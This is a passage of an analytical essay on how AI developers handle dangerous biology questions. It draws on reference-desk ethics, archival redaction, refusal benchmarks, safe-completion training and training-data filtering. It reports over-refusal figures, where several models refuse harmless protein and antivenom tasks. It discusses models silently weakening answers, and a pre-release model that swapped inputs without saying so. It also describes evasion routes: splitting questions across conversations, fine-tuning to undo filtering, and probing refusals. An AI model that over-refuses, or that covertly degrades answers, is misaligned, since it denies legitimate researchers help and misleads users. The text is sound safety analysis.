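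Stricter models tended to refuse more harmless questions, but a developer can improve how a model handles one kind of question without making it much worse on the other. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same period. Nearly all the models did poorly on one subject within the most dangerous set, and most answered every question on it.

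The specialists used their own judgement to decide what models should refuse, so some of what they count as over-refusal may be deliberate caution by a developer. BioTIER also records only whether a model gave the substance of what the user asked for, not whether the answer was right. It measures access to information and does not directly estimate uplift.

This limits what we can learn from BioTIER about availability. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, and Marshall and colleagues accept that a strict model offers much less protection when an equally capable permissive one is available. But refusal by a better model can still help if the permissive one gives wrong advice, as models did in the 2025 laboratory trial. Developers should therefore regularly check how good the help available elsewhere is. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness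 with BioTIER* puts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, only about four months behind the best closed ones.

### A worked example

RAND's tests and the idea of uplift can be combined in one rule. A developer should restrict a class of questions only if the expected added harm from misuse is greater than the loss to legitimate users. In symbols, it restricts when

A × p × D > N × c

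Here A is the number of would-be attackers who ask in a year, p is how much an answer raises each one's chance of success, and D is the damage from a successful attack. N is the number of legitimate questions the model would refuse, and c is the average loss from each refusal.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose five would-be attackers and 100,000 legitimate users each ask a model one question a year about a laboratory method. A successful attack would do £100 billion of damage, and each attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. If good help is available elsewhere, the model raises that chance by only 1%. If it is available nowhere else, the model doubles the chance.

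| | Similar help available elsewhere | Help available only from this model |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in each attacker's chance of success | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected added harm per year | £50,000 | £5 million |
| Average loss per legitimate question refused | £2 | £20 |
| Total loss to legitimate users per year | £200,000 | £2 million |
| Decision | Answer | Restrict |

Legitimate users also lose more from a restriction when the help is unique. In the example, their loss rises tenfold while the added harm rises a hundredfold, because many scientists can ask a supervisor or colleague and an attacker usually can't. If both rose by the same proportion, uniqueness would not affect the decision.

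In the right-hand column, the two sides balance when the model makes an attacker 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The pooled estimate from the laboratory trial is also 1.4, but its plausible range runs from a reduction in success to more than a doubling. The trial measured success at single laboratory tasks, and an attack involves much more. Even so, the best available evidence could support either decision, so a developer should publish both its conclusion and the range of its estimates.

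Restricting a narrower class of questions can also change the answer. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 100,000 legitimate questions need the level of detail that helps an attacker. Refusing just those would cost £4,000 in the left-hand column, well below the £50,000 of added harm, so the restriction would now be worthwhile even though similar help exists elsewhere. But the model would have to tell those questions apart from the rest accurately. If it also refused nearly a quarter of the other 98,000, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused BioTIER's harmless questions, the loss would rise to slightly more than the £50,000 of added harm.

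Someone who imagines a big enough disaster can use such a calculation to justify restricting anything. Using the same damage figure for every class of questions would help. Even with rough figures, the calculation is useful because the people proposing a restriction have to estimate what legitimate users would lose, which the Geological Survey's spokesman did not do.

### When harmless pieces combine

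Judging each piece of information separately can miss a danger that appears only when someone combines them. RAND's researchers did not study new information created this way, though they accepted that an attacker might gain more from several datasets together than from any one alone.

Suppose a plan has three steps and an attacker working alone has a 1 in 10 chance of managing each. The chance of completing all three is 1 in 1,000. If a model's help raises the chance on one step to 1 in 2, the overall chance rises to 5 in 1,000, an increase of 4 in 1,000. Three reviewers, each looking at one step, would each find that small increase and might approve the answer. But help with all three steps raises the overall chance to 125 in 1,000, an increase about ten times the sum of the reviewers' figures.

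Archive readers have always been able to combine files, but this took time and skill, whereas a model does it on request. A user can also spread the questions over several conversations or several models, as Zhang's participants were free to do, so a classifier that checks one question at a time will not detect the plan behind them.

A developer can reduce the risk by restricting only one of the three steps. If the model helps with two and refuses the third, the attacker's chance of success falls from 125 in 1,000 to 25 in 1,000. It makes sense to refuse the step that is hardest to learn elsewhere and has the fewest legitimate uses. Reviewers need to start from the whole plan to identify that step.

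The argument that harmless pieces of information can be dangerous in combination needs a limit, because almost any fact could be part of some plan. The National Archives set no such limit in its category for anything useful to terrorists, and neither did the CIA when it removed harmless papers to hide sensitive ones. Anyone who wants to restrict a harmless-looking piece should have to name the other pieces, explain what they all produce together, and show that this piece is the one an attacker would struggle to replace.

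## Answering a dangerous question: evidence from the reference desk

A developer that has decided which questions are dangerous still has to decide how its model should treat the person who asks one. Librarians face the same decision at the reference desk. Since the 1970s, a few researchers have gone to reference desks undercover and asked disturbing questions to see how librarians respond. Researchers now run similar tests on AI models, with thousands of attempts instead of a dozen.

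### The bomb question

In a study published in 1976, Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, asked for help with a bomb at six public and seven academic libraries. He tried to look like a person of questionable character. Rootes (2003) explains in *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach* that Hauptman first made sure he was speaking to the reference librarian. He then asked about the properties of an explosive and whether a small device could blow up a suburban house.

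Holt (2003), in *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts*, describes the librarians' help as "relatively unquestioning (if sometimes ineffective)". Hauptman thought the librarians had shirked their responsibility, because their duty to community safety outweighs their duty to protect a reader's right to seek information.

Thirteen visits by one man can't show whether the librarians weighed the danger and chose to help or treated the question as routine. But the study started an argument. Hauptman (1991) recalled in *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information* that librarians had published virtually nothing on professional ethics before the study, although the American Library Association's code of ethics dated from 1939.

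One reply pointed out that the suspicious visitor really was a scholar doing research, so the librarians who gave him the benefit of the doubt were right about him. This argument has merit because nearly everyone who asks an alarming question has a harmless reason, but it doesn't help with the rare person who has a bad one. Holt accepts that a librarian with concrete knowledge of a plot must consult their conscience, but objects to treating curiosity as evidence of a plot. He gives the example of Amy Simpson, who read a newspaper article headlined "Bomb School" on a shared computer at her apartment complex in North Carolina. The article was about demolitions training at a military base. Someone saw her reading it, and some days later the police came to her door.

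Hauptman's later advice shows how hard his position is to apply. Luo's *Ethical Issues in Reference* reproduces Hauptman's list of ten marks of ethical reference service, which include serving everyone equally and objectively, but also not sacrificing everything to provide information. Hauptman's experiment put those two in conflict, since his appearance was part of what should have alarmed the librarians. A librarian who judged people by appearance would turn away many who were harmless and help a bomber who dressed well.

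Robert Dowd later ran a similar test with a question about an illegal drug. In Slovenia, Juznic, Urbanija and colleagues investigated whether public librarians would be reluctant to help with questions about suicide, necrophilia and pictures of corpses (*Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?*, 2001). They concluded that the problem was the quality of the reference service, not ethical reluctance.

Library users also get poor service when they ask about ordinary subjects. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* describes covert tests at 26 American libraries, where the questions were about government documents. So when a reader asks about explosives and leaves with nothing, the librarian may not have known where to look. Anyone who counts refusals, by people or by models, has to distinguish unwillingness to answer from inability.

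Bad service may have prevented some harm, much as wrong advice from 2025 models may have held back beginners in the laboratory. But it is a poor safeguard because it mostly stops people who give up easily. A determined attacker can ask at another library, and a developer's next model may not make the same mistakes.

### Asking why

Librarians are trained to hold a reference interview, a short conversation to find out what the reader needs, which is often not what they first ask for. According to *Module 1*, a training text for reference staff, readers may request what they think the library has, or something easy because they don't want to be a bother. Someone who asks for the chemistry books may only want to know whether two cleaning products are safe to use together. A librarian who asks what the information is for can find a better and often shorter answer.

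Some librarians have also seen the interview as a chance to protect readers from harmful information. Bunge, in *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, rejects this as paternalism because readers know their own situation and have a right to run their own lives. He quotes Dorothy Broderick, who believed that most people with access to all points of view will choose what is least destructive for themselves and for society. Bunge compares the librarian to a trustee. The librarian knows more about finding information and owes the reader competent, honest help, while the reader decides what to do with the information.

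The argument works well when the reader bears most of the risk, as with a question about a drug they intend to take. It works less well for a question about a bomb, because Broderick's claim is about most people and the case for restricting weapons information is based on a very small number of them.

Asking about purpose is also a poor way to find that small number. Reference librarians serve strangers "whose needs and capabilities they cannot really know", as Samuel Rothstein put it in a passage Bunge quotes, and have to answer on the spot. Someone planning an attack can claim to be writing a thriller, as some people who ask about bombs really are. Hauptman tried to look suspicious, but a real attacker would try not to.

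Even a skilled interviewer would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose, with invented figures, that five would-be attackers and 100,000 harmless people ask about a dangerous method in a year. An interviewer who spotted four of the five attackers and wrongly suspected only 5% of the harmless people would flag 5,004 people. About one in 1,250 of them would be an attacker.

An AI model is less able than a librarian to spot someone who keeps changing his cover story. If one story fails, the user can open a new conversation and try another, and can get through dozens in an afternoon. A librarian would probably notice the same man coming back and claiming a different profession.

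A model should still ask about purpose when that would improve the answer. A nurse and a novelist who both ask about poisoning need different things. A user's stated purpose can also be a good reason to refuse, since people sometimes say they want to hurt someone. But an unverified claim should not unlock details that the model withholds from everyone else. The developer should release those only to users it has vetted in some way.

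### Suicide manuals and the public

Librarians' views on access can differ greatly from the public's. The Library Research Center at the University of Illinois surveyed 1,181 people about library services, including whether libraries should hold books that describe how to commit suicide. Of the public, 10% thought such books should be available to anyone, and 71% did not want them in the library. Of the librarians sampled, 66% would have made them available to anyone.

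The public's answer doesn't settle the matter. Librarians defend openness partly to protect readers from majorities, and people might have answered differently about a particular reader, such as a nurse or a bereaved parent. The survey also asked about whole books, and a book on suicide may contain much besides methods. But a gap of 56 percentage points should make any profession cautious about claiming to speak for its users. An AI developer that copied the librarians' position would adopt one that most of the public rejected on this subject, so it would need to defend the choice openly instead of presenting it as neutral.

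Questions about suicide also differ from questions about bomb-making because the person asking may be the one in danger, perhaps during a crisis that will pass. A librarian can see that someone is distressed and stay with them. A model usually has only the user's words, so it has more reason to respond to signs of distress in those words and to keep discussing suicide while leaving out details of methods.

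Librarians often face such cases without a rule to follow. Luo surveyed 212 American reference librarians, most of them in universities. More than 60% were moderately or very familiar with the American Library Association's code of ethics, but only about a quarter applied it when they had a dilemma. Most asked a supervisor or colleague. Only 38.1% were sure their institution had an ethics policy. Two readers with the same question could easily get different treatment, depending on who was at the desk.

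### Answering with the dangers

In 2014 *The Reference Librarian* published a proposal for handling questions about explosives and dangerous drugs. The librarian would offer information about the risks of making and using these materials, with real examples of what has gone wrong, instead of refusing or just fetching a manual. This would be done in the hope of deterring some people from searching for instructions on their own.

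This approach suits a curious teenager or someone thinking of trying a drug, since they are the ones likely to get hurt. It will do less to discourage someone who wants to hurt others and accepts the risk. It can also amount to a refusal, as when a reader asks how a drug affects the heart and gets only a lecture on addiction. Information about danger works best when added to whatever else the librarian can properly give.

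OpenAI adopted a related method for its models in 2025. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on how a request sounded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports a failure of this approach in one of those models, o3, which fully answered a technical question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

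Safe completion shifts attention from the user's apparent intent to the content of the answer. The model answers harmless questions in full. On a restricted subject, it gives a general explanation without details someone could act on. If even a general explanation would be unsafe, it declines, briefly says why and suggests an alternative. For questions about illegal activity, OpenAI's policy considers whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A question about how car thieves operate gets a broad account of well-known methods. Intent still matters if a user says he wants to blow up a building, in which case the model refuses to give even general information.

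During training, OpenAI scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and from 0 to 1 for safety (s), and multiplies the two to get the reward (r):

r = h × s

In an invented example, a complete set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A safe general explanation might score 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to prefer the explanation.

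One weakness of multiplying the scores is that an answer that helps fully but breaks the policy slightly, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, gets 0.7 overall and beats the safe explanation. That may be tolerable for a question about car theft, but not for one about pathogens. OpenAI gives severe or definite violations a safety score of 0, so much depends on what its graders count as severe. In the most dangerous parts of biology, they should give 0 to any answer that reveals even a little dangerous information.

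Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. On 620 prompts about biological risk, the safe-completion model was as safe as the one trained to refuse, and scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness. Human reviewers compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

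The team also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. On biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The models differed in many other ways, so safe completion may not explain the whole difference.

This is good evidence that partial answers can work better than a choice between answering fully and refusing, but it comes from the company that developed the method. An AI model did most of the grading, and its helpfulness scale gave a flat refusal the lowest possible score, so adding almost any useful explanation would raise the result. In the controlled comparison, the new method was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. The graders also judged each answer separately, so the tests provide little evidence about a user who combines several safe-looking answers.

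*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious variant, in which the model refuses the same questions as before but explains why and offers an alternative. A developer could use both approaches. For the small set of questions closest to a mass-casualty weapon, a helpful refusal is safer than a partial answer. For the much larger set around it, users lose less if the model gives the safe part and tells them that it has left something out.

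### Refusing routine science

Two benchmarks from 2026 show that models are far from doing this reliably in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May on 141 requests for help with protein design, arranged in 47 sets of three. The requests in each set described the same kind of task but involved different proteins: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. If a model refused one request in a set and answered another, the likely reason was the protein.

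The team put each request to each model five times, and a panel of three AI judges classified most of the responses. The team also used a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, with no medical or defensive purpose, to test whether the models could recognise obvious danger. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models.

| Model | Harmless human protein | Highest-risk protein | Plainly harmful request |
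|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A model can refuse many requests and still judge risk poorly. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything, so it hardly distinguished a human protein from a toxin. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Opus's refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Scientists lost help, and the test showed no gain in safety in the highest-risk group because version 4.6 already refused every request there.

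Weidener and colleagues rank the models by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless proteins from the rate for the highest-risk ones. Grok 4.20 comes first with 0.787 out of a possible 1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.132. But this method counts every refusal in the highest-risk group as correct, even though those requests look like legitimate research. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. If the plainly harmful requests are used instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.922, close to Grok's 0.970. The ranking therefore depends on a judgment about what models should refuse, which can't be made from the benchmark results alone.

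Partial answers are also hard to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them to 64.3% of the highest-risk requests, and eight other models often did the same. Some may have been the careful general explanations that safe-completion training is meant to produce, while others may have been a warning followed by the dangerous part. Across the nine models, only 32.4% of the partial answers gave a safety reason for leaving information out, so many of the omissions may have been unrelated to safety.

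*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, July 2026) came closer to Hauptman's method but disguised the dangerous requests. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can open files and use software tools. The 61 routine tasks came from published research and often contained alarming words. The other 46 looked ordinary but hid a hazard in an attached file or dataset. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as antivenom researchers do. One disguised task was to help produce an unnamed protein that could be recognized as toxic only from its sequence.

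The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with disguised hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, whereas refusing at random would have produced about the same rate on both.

Most refusals came from the developer's filter, which blocked requests before the model could process them. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Such filters seem to react to alarming words, just as the neighbour did on seeing Amy Simpson reading about a "Bomb School".

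Asking a model to judge whether a task was safe, instead of carrying it out, helped a little. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the disguised tasks when asked to judge them, compared with 13% when asked to do them. However, filters blocked so many tasks that the sample was small. The models' judgement was also unreliable. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that its filter blocked.

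The tests are deliberately hard because the routine tasks contain words likely to set off a filter and the disguised tasks avoid them. The results therefore don't measure the error rate for everyday questions. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them. Both benchmarks come from companies involved in AI for biology, which probably have an interest in fewer refusals. Even so, BioTIER's specialists also found that strict models refuse a good deal of harmless biology.

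Together, the two benchmarks suggest that the stricter models would nearly always refuse someone like Hauptman, who made his purpose obvious, but would often miss an attacker who hid it. They also suggest that one safeguard can undercut another, because training a model to give the safe part of an answer has no effect on requests that a filter blocks first. OpenAI introduced this kind of training, called safe completions, with GPT-5, yet GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the harmless protein tasks.

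### What changes when a model answers

Bunge distinguishes helping readers find and use sources, which is a librarian's job, from interpreting those sources or advising readers on what to do. This is why reference librarians don't give medical or legal advice. A model does both in the same reply, so its developer bears more responsibility for the result than a librarian does for a book.

When a question is too sensitive for tailored advice, the model can fall back on what a librarian would do, which is to explain the subject in general terms and name a textbook, a professional body or a safety office. The user can still learn more but doesn't get help with troubleshooting, which is the hardest part to get from a book. The model shouldn't do this for the most dangerous methods, because pointing to the best source would save an attacker much of the work.

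Not being able to see the user matters less than it may seem, except when someone is in distress, because appearance and manner were never good evidence of malice. A model that can't see a user's clothes avoids one source of prejudice, but the user's spelling, dialect or name can still bias its answers. Developers can test for this with matched questions, as they can for political bias.

A bigger difference between librarians and models is scale. A librarian's mistake affects one reader, but a filter that misclassifies antivenom research as poisoning will obstruct every laboratory that relies on the model. A single refusal can also stop a long analysis that a model is running.

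But scale also makes testing much easier. Hauptman made 13 visits, while Wintermute and colleagues ran 5,136 trials. A developer can run thousands of trials before each release, using both harmless questions that sound alarming and dangerous ones that sound harmless, and publish the refusal rates for each. If the tests included only openly malicious requests, a filter that just spots alarming words would score well.

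Most of Luo's librarians asked someone else when they were unsure, and developers could also copy this. A filter that finds a worrying word in a request could pass it to a slower check, in which a second model reads the attached files and considers what the finished work would enable. This would cost more to run than an instant block, and the early results suggest that current models would still miss most hidden hazards. But the decision would at least be based on the biology in the request, and the antivenom researcher might get an answer.

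## Withholding part of an answer: redaction, visible marks and removed training data

A careful check will often show that only one part of a request is harmful. Archivists handle such cases by redaction, which means removing part of a document and marking that something is missing. A developer can copy most of this procedure when a model withholds part of an answer, but it is harder to copy when the developer has removed a subject from the model's training data.

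### How archivists redact a document

The International Council on Archives tells archivists to withhold only as much as they must. If one paragraph of a letter identifies an informant, the reader should still get the rest. An archive may withhold the whole letter if it would have to remove so much that the rest would be misleading or make no sense.

Archivists redact a photocopy and never mark the original. They black out or cut out the restricted words on the copy, then photocopy that page again for the reader, because the words may still be legible under the ink. In an electronic document, they replace the deleted text with marks that fill the same space, so the reader can see how much was removed.

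The reader's copy shows where something is missing, why the archivist removed it and on what authority. Staff store the original in a separate file under the same titles so that they can put everything back when the restriction ends.

When a whole document must be withheld, the archivist puts a withdrawal sheet in its place. The council's sample sheet gives the type of document, its date, sender, recipient and subject, the ground for the restriction, and the name of the person who withdrew it. The finding aid still lists the document so that readers can ask for a review, but the archivist replaces any sensitive words in its title. The title of a file named after a suspect might become "Allegations of criminal activity by", followed by a note that the name is restricted.

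The American Library Association treats altering a work as censorship and makes no exception for cuts that readers can see. But an archivist usually redacts a file to release the rest of it, which would otherwise stay closed, whereas a librarian who glues pages together takes away something readers already had. Readers of the redacted file can also see the cut and object to it, and the archive can undo it because the original survives. An archivist who hid the cut or destroyed the original would be doing what the association condemns.

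### The H5N1 papers

Some readers need the missing part, and a dispute over influenza research in 2011 and 2012 was largely about how they would get it. Two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread between people. About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, sent his to *Nature*.

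The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review both papers. The board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this advice to the journals in December 2011, according to official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The government also said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. The advice was not binding, and Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the editors of both journals were waiting to hear how genuine researchers would get the missing information.

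In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions of the two bird flu studies under tight security. They found no practical way to share the redacted details with scientists in many countries and still keep them confidential. Some participants said a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, because neither team had used new methods. The group decided redaction was not viable, given how urgently public health laboratories needed the findings. Export control law was among the legal complications that held up a sharing system in the United States, according to WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012).

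The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further corrections. The majority thought that the revised papers would not soon help anyone make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper contained immediately usable information, and doubted that it would help existing surveillance much. On 20 April the director of the National Institutes of Health announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the majority (The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 papers says US govt*). Both journals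 had published by the end of June.

The board changed its mind after reviewing revised papers and new evidence, so the dispute doesn't prove that redaction can't work. The board still urged the government to build a system of controlled access for the next case. But the redaction plan had two faults that a developer could repeat. Experts could fill in the gaps, and officials had announced the redaction before they had any way to share the full version.

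A developer can avoid the delay more easily than the government could, because it can give approved users fuller answers from its own servers. Stopping people from working out the missing details is harder now than in 2012, because they can ask another model for help. Leaving out a step that any trained biologist would know achieves little.

### Open refusals, marked gaps and silent changes

A model that withholds something can refuse openly, give a partial answer and say that it is partial, or weaken the answer without saying so. An open refusal leaves the user with no answer, but they know to look elsewhere. A marked partial answer, which safe-completion training is meant to produce, usually serves them better. The archivists' warning that what remains after redaction can mislead applies here too. A laboratory procedure with one safety step missing may be worse than no procedure, so the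 model should explain the subject in general terms instead.

In silent weakening, a model deliberately gives a vaguer answer than it could, leaves out a step or states a wrong figure. A serious argument for it is that someone who gets a refusal will try another wording, while an attacker who trusts a faulty answer may waste weeks on it.

But a model that secretly weakened its answers would also mislead everyone it wrongly suspected. The 5,000 harmless people flagged by the invented interviewer would lose some time to an open refusal, but a secretly faulty answer could ruin an experiment or injure someone. Once users learned about such answers, they would have to doubt all the others. An attacker could catch the fault by comparing two models. Silent weakening is therefore a poor policy even in dangerous subjects, where an open refusal withholds just as much.

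SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested before release, sometimes replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and carried on with the task. If a model tells the user about the swap, the result is a kind of marked partial answer; otherwise, the user may mistake it for what they asked for. A swap may not prevent harm, since a method that works on a harmless input may also work on a dangerous one.

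A marked answer should give the same information about what was withheld as the archivist's copy does. The model would say roughly where the gap is, that it left the material out for safety, and whether the rule comes from the law, the developer or the business running the service. Most of the partial answers in Weidener and colleagues' protein tests did not meet this standard.

### Removing texts before training

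Keeping dangerous texts out of a model's training data is most like a library never buying a book. Every library has to choose what to buy, and the American Library Association (2025) calls selection "a process of inclusion". But the association's *Diverse and Inclusive Collections* treats it as censorship to refuse to add a work because it might cause controversy. By that standard, a developer may leave out detailed weapons methods because of the harm they could do, but may not leave out a subject merely because it attracts complaints.

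A reader who sees from a library's catalogue that it lacks a book can borrow it from another library. Users of a model trained on filtered data have no catalogue to check. The model may answer anyway, and they can't easily tell a gap in its knowledge from an ordinary mistake.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, on filtered and unfiltered text. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of words linked to biological threats. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version sent flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which restored many of the harmless ones to the training data.

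The filtered models did far worse on questions about biological threats, scoring no better than chance in one format, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Attackers who have a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it further on texts of their choice). Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

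Filtering did not stop a model from using a dangerous text that someone put in its prompt. A capable model could explain the text and help when the method failed, so with such a model this would help an attacker more than O'Brien and colleagues think. They reason that anyone who can find the text can also read it. They also trained models on false documents about biological threats, misleading the models much as a silent policy would mislead users. This did not reliably suppress the knowledge, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

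### How long the gap lasts

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is not expensive. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs less than $100 for someone who already has suitable texts. Obtaining those texts is the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection they used in their attacks and its test questions together cost more than $200,000 to produce.

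Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, but hardly changed their results on other proteins. The loss varied by virus family, and in the largest model the team could be confident of a loss only for retroviruses. Fine-tuning even that model on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for about $80, so filtering gives weak protection when the missing data are easy to get.

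A developer may be able to make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical texts from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones, and trained the model to do badly on medicine while it learned everything else. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after removing the texts alone. If the same held for the *Deep Ignorance* models, the computing would still cost no more than about $2,000, so the main benefit would be that an attacker had to find more text.

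### What legitimate users lose

O'Brien and colleagues found no loss, but their test of harmless biology used school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics because those overlap with the threat questions. They therefore didn't measure the effect on the people most likely to notice the gap, such as vaccine researchers.

More precise cuts reduce the damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), again using medicine as the stand-in, compared removing whole documents, like withdrawing a file, with removing single tokens, like blacking out a line. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens did less harm to knowledge of biology. It also removed more medical knowledge. Their largest model, trained without the medical tokens, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth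 of the computing. With whole documents removed, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. One version of the method replaced each removed token with a marker, like the marks in an archivist's electronic copy.

The same experiment shows how a filter that covers too much can harm users. The filtered model was ten times less likely to answer common health questions correctly, while its general answers were only slightly worse.

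Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, propose keeping dangerous knowledge and labelling it. They put a marker before hazardous sentences in the training text, then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. Public users never get the marker. Like the archivist's parallel file, this keeps the original intact while restricting access to it. The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training and with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

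| Version of the model | Hazardous questions refused | Responses to hazardous questions with usable dangerous detail | Harmless virology questions answered correctly | Harmless virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Refusal training | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| Unlearning (one leading method) | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |
| Marked text | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |

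After unlearning, the model almost never refused. It gave wrong answers without warning, and some still contained dangerous details. This has much the same effect on the user as silent weakening, even though nobody trained the model to deceive. Marking the text worked better, but the model still refused nearly a third of the harmless questions. These figures come from one run of each method, and AI models judged the answers. Marking works only while the developer controls the weights, since anyone who holds them could supply the marker.

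Lee and colleagues found that models refused more selectively when they knew more about the hazardous subject. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. Both findings could be right, because recognising a subject takes less knowledge than telling a dangerous question from a harmless one within it. A developer that wants narrow refusals has a reason to keep the knowledge in a model it runs on its own servers, and to guard it. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, filtering the training data is the better choice, because refusals are easy to remove.

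O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two on a developer's own servers. The developer filters the model's training data and keeps the removed material in a separate database, which the model can consult only for trusted users. The developer would then still have the removed material, much as an archivist keeps the original of a redacted document, and could open the database later without training a new model.

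Users would still need to know that the gap exists. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, warns that filtering also lets a censor selectively remove unwanted facts or viewpoints. A developer could address that concern by publishing a withdrawal sheet for its training data, listing the subjects it filtered, the reason for each, the share of text it removed, and the results of tests on neighbouring subjects, including virology.

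### When the notice gives something away

That sheet should not list the texts themselves, because such a list would be an attention hazard. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but kept back the texts they had filtered out.

A model can describe what it leaves out in neutral terms, as archivists do with a neutral title. For example, it can tell the user that it has omitted laboratory details under its developer's biology policy. If it mentions that the missing detail is the temperature for the fourth step, the user knows exactly what to look up. The size of a gap can also help someone guess a short missing word, so on the most dangerous subjects a model should not copy the archivists' practice of showing how much is missing.

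Users can also test guesses. Suppose someone names five ways of altering a virus and asks the model to comment on each. If the model discusses four and declines the fifth, it reveals which one matters. It should give the same neutral refusal to all five, even though this withholds some harmless information. The CIA similarly withheld harmless papers to hide which ones were sensitive, but it did so secretly. A developer can publish the rule that its model refuses all such comparisons, so that users know they can't infer anything about any one item from a refusal.

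## Setting the conditions of access: tiers, reading rooms and friction

An archive may keep a file from the public but show it to a historian of medicine if she signs a form and takes no photographs. This is tiered access, in which the material readers can see, and the conditions for seeing it, vary from reader to reader. It suits dual-use knowledge because a few people badly need details that most people can do without. AI developers ran several such schemes in 2026.

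### One archive's tiers

Wellcome Collection is a museum and library of health and medicine in London. Under its *Access policy*, approved in October 2025, core collections are open by default and every restriction lasts for a defined period. The table lists the main categories.

| Category | Test | What a reader must do |
|---|---|---|
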